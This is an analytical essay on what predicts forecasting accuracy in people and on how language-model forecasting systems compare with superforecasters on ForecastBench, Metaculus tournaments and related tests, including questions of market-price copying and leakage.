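Effort mattered more in the first season, when volunteers chose how much to do. Until about 40 questions had resolved, the number of forecasts a person had made predicted their later accuracy better than their past accuracy did. The model also included the number of different questions they had tried, so this result partly reflects how often they revised their forecasts. In the second season, when payment made people's activity levels more similar, past accuracy was the better predictor from the start.

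If effort were the main cause of lasting differences, accuracy should have become much less consistent when effort was more equal. The correlation between halves rose from 0.36 to 0.54, but people also answered about four times as many questions, which alone would have raised it to about 0.69 by the Spearman-Brown formula. Accuracy may therefore have been a little less consistent for the same number of questions once effort was more equal. With the item response estimates, the correlation was 0.66, close to the formula's prediction. The two groups differed in more than their pay, so the comparison is rough, but most of the consistency seems to have remained.

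### Five kinds of predictor

Atanasov and Himmelstein compared many more measures for the 515 Good Judgment Project members mentioned earlier. They all worked alone, so team quality can't explain the differences between them. The researchers correlated measures from one random half of each person's questions with accuracy on the other half. Intelligence, personality and knowledge scores came from separate tests. In the table, a positive number means better forecasts.

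| Kind of predictor | Measure | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Past accuracy | Standardised Brier score | 0.74 |
| | Discrimination | 0.57 |
| | Calibration | 0.36 |
| Agreement with peers | Closeness to the crowd, all forecasts | 0.60 |
| | Closeness to the crowd, first forecasts only | 0.52 |
| Behaviour | Changing forecasts in small steps | 0.45 |
| | Updating often | 0.32 |
| | Making bold first forecasts | 0.15 |
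| | Answering more questions | −0.25 |
| Disposition | Fluid intelligence | 0.27 |
| | Actively open-minded thinking | 0.10 |
| | Conscientiousness | −0.13 |
| Expertise | Political knowledge | 0.10 |
| | Advanced degree | −0.01 |
| | Self-rated expertise | 0.00 |

Agreement with peers is an intersubjective score that measures how far a forecast is from the crowd's combined forecast, so organisers can calculate it before anyone knows the outcome. It predicts accuracy because the crowd is usually close to right.

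People's ratings of their own expertise were almost perfectly consistent from one half of the questions to the other (0.97) but had no relation to accuracy. Their behavior on the site was a much better indicator of accuracy than these ratings.

The behaviour results also help separate effort from judgment. Updating often takes work, but moving a forecast from 40% to 45% takes no more work than moving it from 40% to 80%. The size of a person's changes predicted accuracy better than their frequency did, which fits the idea that accurate forecasters are good at judging how much a piece of news should matter. However, people whose first forecasts are badly wrong have to make large changes later, so small changes may partly reflect a good first forecast.

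People who answered more questions were less accurate, the opposite of what the 2017 study of question choice described earlier found. Perhaps they gave each question less thought. Either way, counting how much someone does is a poor way to measure useful effort.

Atanasov and Himmelstein also fitted a regression that drops any predictor that doesn't improve the predictions enough. Without past accuracy, its main predictors were closeness to the crowd, bold first forecasts and updating. Fluid intelligence kept only a tiny weight, and political knowledge, open-mindedness and education dropped out. When past accuracy was included, intelligence dropped out too.

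Intelligence may still have an effect. If intelligent people forecast well partly because they revise more sensibly, a statistical model that already includes their revisions will show little additional effect of intelligence. For the same reason, researchers who control for behaviour may remove part of the skill they are trying to measure.

### The Forecasting Proficiency Test

General-purpose tests may predict accuracy weakly because they leave out the reasoning that forecasters use most. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* is an attempt to test that reasoning directly. Its developers tried out about twenty measures, including these:

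- **Denominator neglect.** People have to see that 1 chance in 10 is better than 9 chances in 100, although nine is the bigger number.
- **Bayesian updating.** People revise a probability as evidence arrives. In the classic version, one bag holds 70% red chips and another holds 30%, and someone draws from a bag picked at random, putting each chip back. After three reds in a row, the probability that it is the mostly red bag is 0.7³ / (0.7³ + 0.3³), or about 93%.
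- **Number series.** This is the same kind of task as in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition.
- **Decision rules.** People apply a stated rule to a set of options, for example by finding the cheapest product that meets a minimum standard on every feature.

The test also includes the real forecasting questions that Setti and colleagues modelled. The 1,194 people in the main study answered them in weekly waves, and the researchers checked the test against forecasts from separate waves.

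The top 20% of people who took the current version made forecasts about as accurate as those of previously identified superforecasters, and two thirds of the superforecasters scored above the 75th percentile.

This version explains 75% of the variance in accuracy, but much of that comes from its forecasting questions. An earlier version explained a little over 60%, and its cognitive tasks alone explained about 40%. Forecasting questions make sense in a test for hiring forecasters, but they are another measure of past accuracy. Someone who follows commodity prices, or happens to have more free time that month, will do well both on the forecasts in the test and on those used to check it. The 75% is therefore good evidence that accuracy is consistent over a few weeks, but it is little help in explaining the cause, for which the 40% from the cognitive tasks is more useful.

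The superforecasters' results suggest that their original lead did not come from judgment alone. Two thirds of them scored above the 75th percentile. If their scores are about as spread out as everyone else's, their average is about 1.1 standard deviations above the mean, well below the 2.4 or so expected in the season that earns them the title. Luck and teamwork, discussed earlier, probably explain part of the difference. The questions may also allow less of a lead, since nobody can forecast next month's petrol price very much better than a sensible person who looks at recent prices.

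### How far cognitive tests alone can go

*Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (Merkle, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) supports the 40% figure with an analysis of the cognitive tasks that leaves out the forecasting questions. The first sample was 170 people recruited through Facebook for a pilot study, who took the tests and made forecasts on 15 questions about economics, politics and entertainment. The second was the 1,194 people in the main study, about eight months later, who made forecasts on 36 questions.

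The researchers reduced each person's 20 test scores to one number and correlated it with their forecasting error. The correlation was −0.71 in the pilot and about −0.67 in the larger sample, so the number explained about 50% and 45% of the variation in accuracy, respectively. They fitted the model that produced this number only to the test scores, so they could not have tuned it to the forecasts. Scoring the larger sample with the pilot's settings gave almost the same number for each person (the two versions correlated at 0.99).

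An adaptive test chooses the task that would be most informative for someone at each person's apparent level. Merkle and colleagues simulated one using pilot data from 146 people who had completed every task. The procedure always started with denominator neglect, which takes two or three minutes per version and alone correlated with accuracy at more than 0.5. A fixed set of short tests lasting 17 minutes reached a correlation of 0.61, compared with 0.70 for all 103 minutes of testing. The adaptive procedure put the tasks in much the same order for everyone, so a single fixed order would work nearly as well.

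These tests explain 45% of the variation, while traits explained only 11% to 14% in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, partly because there were more tests and they were more similar to forecasting. Everyone also answered set questions at set times, which removed much of the noise that comes from people choosing their own questions and updating at different times. Another likely reason is that the samples included more people who found the exercise difficult.

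Merkle and colleagues found that most of the tasks gave more information about people with below-average proficiency than about those with above-average proficiency. The Forecasting Proficiency Test is also better at finding poor forecasters than elite ones. A minority of very weak participants can produce a large correlation between test scores and forecasting accuracy, even if the tests can't rank anyone else. Suppose 20% of people misunderstand the instructions or don't try, and score on average three standard deviations worse than the others on both the tests and the forecasts. Even if test scores and accuracy are unrelated within each group, they will correlate at 0.59 across the whole sample.

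That example is extreme, and the real tests do give some information about people above the average. But it shows why a correlation of 0.67 in the general public doesn't mean that the same tests explain the differences among good forecasters. Those differences matter most to the general-skill view because it is meant to explain what makes the best forecasters exceptional.

### Is probabilistic reasoning separate from intelligence?

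*The Forecasting Proficiency Test* provides the most direct evidence for something beyond intelligence. It found that sensitivity to base rates (how common something is to begin with) and Bayesian reasoning predicted accuracy even after controlling for traditional measures of general intelligence. Among people who do equally well on an ordinary intelligence test, those who are better at these kinds of reasoning tend to be better forecasters.

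One explanation is that forecasting needs a distinct skill at reasoning about probabilities. Another is that these tasks also measure intelligence, and a second measure helps because the first was imperfect.

Suppose forecasting accuracy depends on intelligence and luck, and correlates with true intelligence at 0.7. Two tests measure only intelligence, each with a reliability of 0.6. One uses abstract patterns, and the other uses problems about chips and bags. The pattern test alone explains 29% of the variation in accuracy, and the two together explain 37%. After controlling for the pattern test, the chips test still correlates with accuracy at 0.32. A researcher could easily conclude that the chips test measures a special forecasting skill, when it is only a second noisy measure of intelligence.

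The pilot data show that this is a serious possibility. Scores on Raven's matrices, a standard test of abstract reasoning, correlated at 0.58 with each version of the denominator neglect task, at 0.57 with number series, at 0.54 with decision rules, and at 0.45 and 0.48 with the two Bayesian tasks. Denominator neglect is thus about as closely related to Raven's matrices as number series, a task psychologists use to measure intelligence.

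Correcting for measurement error narrows the gap further but doesn't close it. The two versions of the denominator neglect task correlated at 0.82 and the two Bayesian tasks at 0.75, which roughly indicates their reliabilities. If Raven's matrices had a reliability of 0.7, its correlation with denominator neglect would rise to about 0.77 and its correlation with Bayesian updating to about 0.64. Bayesian updating would then share about 40% of its variation, excluding measurement error, with abstract reasoning. The rest could reflect a separate skill, parts of intelligence that a pattern test doesn't cover, or both.

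Psychologists have had a similar argument about rationality. Keith Stanovich holds that intelligence tests miss rational thinking, partly because they tell people to do their best, whereas people in daily life often act on their first thought. He and his colleagues built a long battery of tests for common reasoning errors. *Good judgment* (Yagudin, Grilo and Leech, 2023) reports that scores on the battery correlate at 0.695 with a measure similar to IQ, so intelligence accounts for nearly half of the variation in scores. But it also cites a finding that the Cognitive Reflection Test explained a further 11.2% of the variation in performance on reasoning-error tasks after researchers controlled for intelligence and thinking style.

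Yagudin and colleagues agree with critics that the battery is of limited practical interest, because nobody has shown that it predicts important outcomes better than IQ does. The results of the Forecasting Proficiency Test weaken that objection for forecasting tasks, since people care about forecasting accuracy. But forecasters in the test have to put numbers on their uncertainty. Being comfortable with probabilities helps them express a forecast as well as reach one, and the correlation reflects both advantages.

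To tell whether probabilistic reasoning is a separate skill or just another measure of intelligence, researchers would need several good tests of each. They could then estimate intelligence from what the standard intelligence tests have in common, rather than from one imperfect score, and check whether probabilistic reasoning still predicted forecasting accuracy. Merkle and colleagues instead assumed that a single dimension underlies all 20 scores. They made this assumption for practical reasons and call it "surely" wrong, so the success of their one-number summary is not evidence that there is only one ability.

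### What fills the gap

Much of the lasting difference between forecasters remains unexplained by anything researchers have measured. In the first two years of the Good Judgment Project, all the measures together accounted for about 41% of the variation in accuracy. Since the accuracy scores had a reliability of 0.88, more than half of the lasting variation was unexplained.

The general-skill view predicts an unexplained remainder like this one, but the remainder doesn't have to be a single skill. It could combine many untested advantages, such as the habit of checking a second source or a good memory for past cases. It also includes errors in measuring the things that researchers did test. Evidence for one skill would have to show that the remainder carries over between topics. For instance, people who forecast elections better than expected from their intelligence and effort should also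 forecast oil prices better than expected. None of these studies reports that comparison.

The view that the factor has many causes fits the results more easily. Intelligence, ways of updating and practice with probabilities all predict accuracy, but none predicts it nearly as well as a forecaster's past record does. Their importance also changes with the setting. Education mattered among volunteers but not among paid workers, and activity mattered more when people could choose how much to do. However, this view is hard to refute because its supporters can always attribute whatever remains unexplained to unmeasured causes.

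The results count most heavily against a strong version of the subject view. Scores on tasks about chips, fractions and number patterns, which involve no economics or politics, explain nearly half of the variation in accuracy on economic and political questions, so subject knowledge can't be most of what separates forecasters on questions like these. However, the researchers chose questions that ordinary people could understand, and averaged accuracy over several topics, which hides much of any advantage on a single topic. A general political quiz also doesn't measure specialist knowledge. Himmelstein and colleagues note that their forecasters probably lacked deep familiarity with most of the questions, and leave open whether the results would hold where people know the subject well.

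Training offers another way to test whether forecasting depends on something besides intelligence, since a short course in probability is unlikely to make anyone much more intelligent. Atanasov and Himmelstein describe a study of the Hybrid Forecasting Competition in which people who completed optional training forecast better than those who didn't, by 0.42 standard deviations. Better forecasters may have been more willing to take the course, but the researchers concluded, partly from experimental data, that most of the difference came from the training. If they are right, part of forecasting skill is neither intelligence nor knowledge of a subject, and people can learn it in an afternoon. That part may still be a set of separate techniques rather than one general skill.

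## How accurate are language models, and what do their scores measure?

By late 2026, the best AI systems had roughly matched top human forecasters on ordinary questions, so researchers can test the three views of forecasting ability on language models as well as on people. But a model can get a good score in ways that mostly weren't open to volunteers in the Good Judgment Project. The answer to a question about the past may be in its training data, and on a question about the future it may repeat a prediction market's price, which already reflects many people's judgments. A good score is therefore evidence of forecasting ability only to the extent that it is better than the score these shortcuts would produce.

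### How ForecastBench works

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) introduced the best-known test of AI forecasting, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. Every two weeks the institute releases new questions about events that haven't happened yet, and developers have 24 hours to submit their systems' probabilities. The test has two kinds of question, which count equally towards the overall score (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, *How well can large language models predict the future?*).

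Each round has 250 dataset questions and 250 market questions. A program writes the dataset questions by filling in templates from data series. One asked whether the Philippines would have more riots in a given month than its recent average, and another asked whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold a particular world record a month later. The institute takes the market questions from the forecasting platforms Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. One asked whether fighting between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 military casualties between June and September 2025.

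The institute builds each question set ten days before the forecasts are due and records the latest value of each data series and the latest price (or crowd forecast) on each platform. On the main "tournament" leaderboard, developers may use search, several models at once or any other scaffold. The prompts include the recorded prices, so a system answering a market question starts from a human crowd's estimate. A separate "baseline" leaderboard ranks models that are given no prices or tools.

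Scores now appear as a Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds define in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* as (1 − √Brier score) × 100. Higher is better, so a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 50 and one with perfect foresight scores 100. A Brier score of 0.09 becomes a Brier Index of 70.

### The human baseline

The superforecasters on the leaderboard made their forecasts in July 2024. Over nine days, 39 of them worked on 200 questions, each starting with 20 chosen at random. About halfway through, they moved to a group stage in which they could read one another's forecasts and reasons, discuss them and answer extra questions. Each question received at least three forecasts, and eight on average, and the researchers scored the median. They also surveyed 500 members of the public. The table shows the Brier scores that Karger and colleagues published. Lower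 scores are better.

| | Dataset questions | Market questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median forecast) | 0.118 | 0.074 | 0.096 |
| Public (median forecast) | 0.153 | 0.089 | 0.121 |
| Best model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given market prices) | 0.138 | 0.107 | 0.122 |

The best model without access to the prices scored 0.136. Some of the market questions were still open at that point, so the researchers scored forecasts on those by their distance from the platform's latest crowd forecast. The early market scores were therefore partly intersubjective, meaning that they rewarded agreement with the crowd.

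A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's October 2025 update objected that comparing one model with the median of a group is unfair. On the Brier score, where lower is better, a group's average forecast beats the average score of its members by the variance of their forecasts. If one person says 60%, another says 80% and the event happens, they score 0.16 and 0.04, an average of 0.10. Their average forecast, 70%, scores 0.09.

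Medians behave much like averages here. If the superforecasters' forecasts on a typical question had a standard deviation of 14 percentage points, the average superforecaster scored about 0.02 worse than the group. That would equal the gap in October 2025 between the superforecasters as a group (0.081 after adjustment for difficulty) and the best model, GPT-4.5 (0.101). A single model that scores slightly worse than the group may therefore be as good as a typical superforecaster. This objection applies less to the leading systems of 2026, which also combine many forecasts.

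### Comparing forecasts made two years apart

Today's systems have never answered the questions that the superforecasters answered in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how hard the old and new questions were. For dataset questions, it uses a statistical model to split each score into a part for the forecaster and a part for the question, estimating both together from everyone's scores. It can then compare forecasters who answered different questions through others who answered some of the same questions as each of them.

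Suppose an old model scored 0.03 worse than the superforecasters on the 2024 questions, and a new model beats the old one by 0.04 on a later set. The new model is then estimated to be 0.01 better than the superforecasters, although they never answered the same questions. This estimate is valid only if the old model was equally good on both sets. But a model's knowledge goes out of date, so it may do worse on later questions. Those questions would then look harder than they were, and the new model would look better than it is. The institute tries to limit this by dropping models from the difficulty estimates once they are more than a year past the end of their training data, but comparing forecasters from 2024 and 2026 then requires a series of comparisons, each with its own error.

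The adjustment for market questions is simpler. The scoring program subtracts the squared error of the market price on the day the forecasts were due. If the market's error is large, the question was hard, and everyone else's errors count for less. This avoids the chain of old models, but it assumes that market error measured difficulty as well in 2026 as in 2024.

### The claim of parity

In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues extended the trend in model scores and projected that models would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were "statistically indistinguishable" from the superforecasters in overall accuracy. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, generates sub-questions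 and search queries, filters the results for relevance and date, collects forecasts from several models, and has another model review their reasoning before it produces a final forecast.

For each system, the institute tested the hypothesis that it was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. Cassi's p-value means that if Cassi and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large, in the same direction, 41% of the time. The superforecasters were still at the top of the table the institute published with the announcement.

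Language models matched the superforecasters first on dataset questions, in May. By July, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard that uses only those questions. The institute considers market questions the better test of human-like judgment, because dataset questions favour anyone who can look up a lot of data and calculate base rates quickly. By then, Cassi's system had also become the first named system to move ahead of the superforecasters on market questions.

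Failing to detect a difference is weak evidence of equality when the data are noisy. The superforecasters have only 57 resolved market questions. Based on the margins of error that a later analysis published for them and for Cassi, the two scores on market questions would have to differ by about 0.024 for the difference to be significant. That is more than the superforecasters' overall lead of 0.020 over GPT-4.5 in 2025, which the institute called modest. The July results therefore rule out a large human lead, but a real difference in either direction is still possible.

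The institute acknowledged most of these problems and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Its results did not appear to be public by early December.

### Good Judgment's reply

Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project, published *Not So Fast* eight days after the announcement. It sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. Its main complaint was that constantly improving machines were being compared with a "frozen" snapshot of people who had worked "largely alone, with minimal updating". The snapshot is old, but the description of people working alone leaves out the group stage, which took up about half of the nine days.

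Superforecasters normally revise their forecasts for as long as a question is open, but ForecastBench scores only one forecast on each market question. Parity on ForecastBench therefore doesn't show whether superforecasters or language models are better at revising forecasts. Revising well was among the strongest correlates of accuracy in the Good Judgment Project.

Good Judgment also raised doubts about the questions themselves. The institute's examples of market questions included whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Forecasters can approach these with sports statistics and climate data, much as they would approach dataset questions. If many market questions are like these, doing well on them is less impressive than the institute's description of "novel, one-off events" suggests.

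The most serious objection came from the institute's own work. In 2025, Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts on market questions correlated at 0.994 with the market prices in its prompts. Its forecast matched the price exactly on 26 of 122 questions, and the median difference was half a percentage point. GPT-4.5 led all other models on market questions at the time, including several newer ones, apparently by copying the prices. Good Judgment complained that nobody had checked whether the leading systems of 2026 were doing the same.

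### What copying the market would score

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined that question in August, using 423,396 forecasts on resolved market questions. The scoring program adjusts for difficulty by subtracting the market's own error, so anyone who submits the market's price from the due date gets an adjusted score of exactly zero. To turn this into a Brier Index, the program adds back the market's average error over all questions, which was 0.0769 in August. Copying the market's price therefore gives a Brier Index of (1 − √0.0769) × 100, or 72.3.

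The prices in the prompts are ten days older than that, and slightly less accurate. Where both prices are known, the newer ones have an average Brier score of 0.0767 and the older ones 0.0843. Copying the price in the prompt instead of the newer one therefore raises the Brier score by 0.0076 and lowers the index to 70.9, which a one-line program with no forecasting ability could get.

| Forecaster | Brier Index on market questions, August 2026 |
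|---|---|
| Always answering 50% | 50 |
| Copying the price in the prompt | 70.9 |
| Copying the price on the due date | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no better than 70.9.

Some forecasters might score above or below the market by luck, so Dominus tested each of the 527 forecasters with at least 50 resolved market questions. Dominus randomly resampled each forecaster's questions 2,000 times to measure how much its average score varied. If all 527 were exactly as good as the market, about 13 would still pass an ordinary test for beating it by chance. Dominus therefore applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which sets a stricter standard so that no more than about 5% of the positive findings should be false. After this correction, 442 forecasters were significantly worse than the market and none were significantly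 better.

Dominus describes the 442 as worse than "the price they were handed", which is a little too harsh, because the test compared them with the later price on the due date. A forecaster who exactly copied the price they were handed would score 0.0076 worse than the due-date price, and might count as significantly worse given enough questions.

The lack of any winner should also be interpreted cautiously, because correcting for 527 tests makes a small real advantage hard to detect. Without the correction, Cassi (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) both beat the market. Dominus argues that the uncorrected test is appropriate for these two because other people had singled them out beforehand. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who have been the benchmark's human reference since 2024. It is less convincing for Cassi. The institute singled it out for topping a leaderboard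 based partly on the same questions, and the best of several hundred entries is likely to have had some luck.

The institute runs its own simple models twice on the same questions, once with the market price in the prompt and once without. Including the price raised their scores in 29 of 30 runs, with a median gain of about 16 index points. Without the price, the typical run scored 51.5, barely better than answering 50% every time. With it, the typical run scored 68.1, which is lower than the models would have scored by copying the price.

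Those 16 points shouldn't be subtracted from Cassi's score. The institute's simple models mostly work without news, so the price gives them a summary of recent events as well as a forecast. A system that searches the web could find much of this information without the price. Nobody outside the companies knows how much, because third-party developers don't enter their systems both with and without the price.

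The superforecasters also had the prices and used them. One wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." On the resolved questions their Brier score was 0.083, compared with 0.100 for the market. On market questions, copying the price in the prompt would achieve about 85% of Cassi's improvement over always answering 50%, and 87% of the superforecasters'. These figures are upper limits on how much of the improvement came from the price, since both would have reached some of the same probabilities without it. But the comparison between them mostly concerns the remaining 13 to 15%.

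Forecasts close to market prices don't prove that an entrant copied them. In August, one anonymous entry among the top 30 was within half a percentage point of the market on 67% of questions. But about half of all market questions have prices within five points of 0% or 100%, and on those, two competent forecasters working independently would often nearly agree.

Dominus's analysis also explains a drop in the superforecasters' published index score. In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reported that superforecasters led the nearest AI on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8. By August the superforecasters' score had fallen to 75.6, although their forecasts hadn't changed. It fell because the questions added since April were harder for the market, which raised the average error that the program adds back for everyone. Index scores from different months therefore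 can't be compared, and only the gap in adjusted Brier scores shows who gained.

### Tests on past events

Waiting for events to happen is slow, so developers often test their systems on questions that have already resolved. This risks leakage, where information from after the forecast date gets into the test. Karger and colleagues point out that a model's training cutoff is only an estimate, and that later rounds of training can add newer facts. Search can also cause leakage, because a system tested as if it were still last September may find an article with the wrong date or an old page that someone has since updated.

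A small amount of leakage can make a model appear to match superforecasters. GPT-4.5's adjusted Brier score was 0.101 in October 2025. If a system with that score found the answers to one question in five and scored zero on them, its average would fall to 0.081, the superforecasters' score, even though it would be no better at forecasting the other questions.

*AIA Forecaster* (2025) claimed parity with superforecasters eight months before the institute did, for a system that searches the web and combines several forecasts. The comparison used ForecastBench questions that had already resolved, so search results could reveal the answers. The developers checked for such leaks and found them in 1.65% of search results. That percentage doesn't establish how much leaks affected accuracy, partly because a system may read many results for each question. If it read 30 and leaks were scattered at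 random, about 39% of questions would have at least one. Leaks probably cluster on a few questions, and many give away little, so the true effect on accuracy could be much smaller than that figure suggests.

The same work gives some evidence that models do more than copy. On 1,610 harder questions from a prediction market, the system was slightly less accurate than the market, but combining their forecasts gave better results than the market alone, which would not happen if the system had just copied the market. Suppose the market typically misses the true probability by 10 percentage points and a model misses by 12, with unrelated errors. Their average would miss by about 7.8. If the model had copied the market, the average would still miss by 10. Leaked answers would also improve the combination, though, so the result is convincing only if the system had no access to them.

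The outside evidence Good Judgment favours most was itself a test on past events. The Financial Times compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions since November 2024, with controls to prevent leakage. The AI did as well as the market, and its written explanations indicated that it relied heavily on market-based trackers. Good Judgment says superforecasters beat the market, for example by keeping their forecast of a September 2025 rate cut at 100% while the market's was in the low 90s.

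That example is weaker evidence than it sounds. Against a market forecast of 92%, a correct forecast of 100% improves the Brier score by only 0.006. If the Fed had not cut rates, the superforecasters would have scored 1 and the market about 0.85. The Fed usually decides on rates eight times a year, so the test covers too few decisions to show whether such confidence improves scores on average. The example does show an AI system relying on a crowd's forecast with no market price in its prompt, because it could look one up.

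### Bots against professionals

Metaculus runs a series of tournaments, now called FutureEval, that avoid several of these problems. It chooses a team of ten professional forecasters ("Pros") for their records and clear explanations. The Pros answer the same new questions as the bots, which can't see the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus picks the ten best bots for the bot team using other questions from the same season, so a bot can't get onto the team through luck on the shared questions. The questions cover yes-or-no events, multiple choices, and quantities, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of 2026.

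On a yes-or-no question, the head-to-head score is 100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability), using the probability each team gave to the actual outcome. If the bots gave that outcome 70% and the Pros gave it 80%, the bots score −13.4. A score of zero means the teams were equally accurate.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
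| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | Not significantly different from 0 (p = 0.935) |

In the second quarter of 2025, Metaculus found a clear lead for the Pros, with no sign that the bots were catching up. A score of −20 means that where the Pros gave the actual outcome 80%, the bots typically gave it about 65%. The second-quarter result was still the latest in July 2026, when Good Judgment wrote that the Pros had won every comparison "by a large margin". In September, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) published the spring figures. In December, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported a gap of about a quarter of a point. The p-value for summer implies a margin of error of roughly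 six points, so the bots may have been slightly better or slightly worse than the Pros.

Individual Pros did better against individual bots than the team result suggests. In spring, nine of the ten Pros beat every bot, and in summer four did. One likely reason is that the Pros can read and discuss one another's forecasts, so each Pro's forecast already reflects some of the group's judgment. The bots work separately, so averaging their forecasts removes more error than averaging the Pros' does. The bot team's score also depends on which bots are included. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far behind the team of ten.

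The scores measure whole systems, not only the language models inside them. Metaculus enters its own simple bots, which search the news, follow one fixed prompt and combine five forecasts. Metaculus reports that the best of these bots came second out of 96 in the second quarter of 2025 but 18th out of 173 in spring 2026, as other developers improved the software around their models. The model still matters. In eight pairs of simple bots that differed only in how much the model reasoned before answering, the version that reasoned more won every time.

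FutureEval reduces copying by hiding the Pros' forecasts from bots, but a bot can still look for a market on the same event. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) notes that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their analysis, so the near tie is partly between AI systems and people who use AI.

### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup attracts more attention because people and bots compete on one public leaderboard. Each season has about fifty questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that in spring 2026, people took the first two places and a bot from the company Preseen came third. By late August, bots held five of the top ten places in the summer Cup, including first. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches.

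The Cup is good evidence that the best bots belong among the leading humans, but its fifty questions are too few to rank the leaders. Aldous's simulations, described earlier, showed that in a large field the best forecaster can finish well down the ranking even after a hundred questions. Partway through the summer season, only two of the people and two of the bots from the spring top ten were in the top ten again.

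### How much of the accuracy is the models' own

Alexander wrote in November 2026 that AI forecasters "equal or beat" top humans on traditional questions, with general-purpose models about six months behind the specialised systems. The evidence for "equal" is good, because two tests with different questions, human experts and scoring rules both found no significant gap, and neither used past events. The evidence for "beat" is weaker, since the Pros were still slightly ahead in summer and Cassi's lead on market questions is within the margin of error. Traditional questions also leave out some that people care about, such as what would happen if a government adopted a policy, and Alexander reports that AI was still behind on those.

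How much of a model's score comes from copying a crowd's forecast depends on the type of question. The share could be largest on ForecastBench's market questions, which come with a crowd's estimate that accounts for most of even superforecasters' accuracy. It is probably smaller in FutureEval, where bots have to find a crowd's forecast themselves and many questions may not have one. Dataset questions come without a crowd's forecast, so copying can't easily explain the models' lead on them. But doing well on them mostly requires finding the right data series and working out how often it moves by a given amount, a narrower skill than judging whether a war will spread.

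Someone who wants an accurate probability on a question that thousands of traders are watching has little reason to care whether a system worked it out or copied it from the market. The difference matters on questions that no one else has tried to answer, where neither a system nor a person has a crowd to copy. No public test has yet compared the leading systems of 2026 with superforecasters on new questions without letting either see other people's forecasts.

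## Do language models' forecasting scores share one factor?

A language model that does well on one test usually does well on others, including tests of coding, science and mathematics. If forecasting is just another such test, models that forecast elections well will also forecast oil prices well, but only because they are more capable in general. Evidence for a separate forecasting skill would have to show that, among models of equal general capability, those that forecast better on one topic also forecast better on others.

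### The general factor in benchmark scores

For *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac collected scores for 3,862 models from the public repository Hugging Face. Many were near-duplicates, so they kept only 591. Scores on 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialised knowledge correlated positively, and one factor accounted for about 66% of the variation, a figure that *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* cites. The results were similar when they removed fewer models, keeping 1,599 or 2,415. Models with more parameters tended to score higher on the factor, with diminishing returns.

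Other collections of tests give different percentages. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* that the first component captures about half the variation in scores across a diverse set of recent benchmarks. *Messier* (2026) examines AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. One component explains 54.8% of the variation when the benchmarks are combined into five groups, such as programming and office work, but 25% to 33.5% when each benchmark counts separately.

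*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports that one factor accounts for 90% of the variance in models' scores on five benchmarks, compared with the usual 40 to 50% for people. This is not evidence that models are twice as "general" as people, because much of the difference comes from how the tests are combined. Averaging tasks into a few groups removes noise and narrow skills, which makes the common factor look larger. With five groups, the first component would also account for at least 20% of the variance even if the scores were unrelated.

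Epoch AI also found a weaker component, which it calls "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models score highest on it. Models that score high on it tend to be better at agent tasks and worse at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI offers two explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, developers improve each ability separately because customers want models that can do many things. Both explanations predict about the same correlations, just as Spearman's and Thomson's theories do for people. Epoch AI considers Claudiness slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's work on coding agents apparently did not make its models exceptional at mathematics.

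### Why models are unlike a sample of people

Newer models are better than older ones at almost everything, which by itself makes scores correlate. Suppose a model's scores on a coding test and a history test are each the sum of a shared time trend and an independent part specific to that test. Across all models, the trend has a variance of 4 and each specific part has a variance of 1. The two scores then have a covariance of 4 and a variance of 5 each, so their correlation is 0.8. Among models of the same generation, the trend is constant and the correlation is zero, so their coding scores would not help predict their history scores.

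Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering a wide range of model release dates show higher correlations because of the time trend in scores. Across 17 benchmarks, it finds a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. The small gap could mean that models are very general, or that the time trend affects every category.

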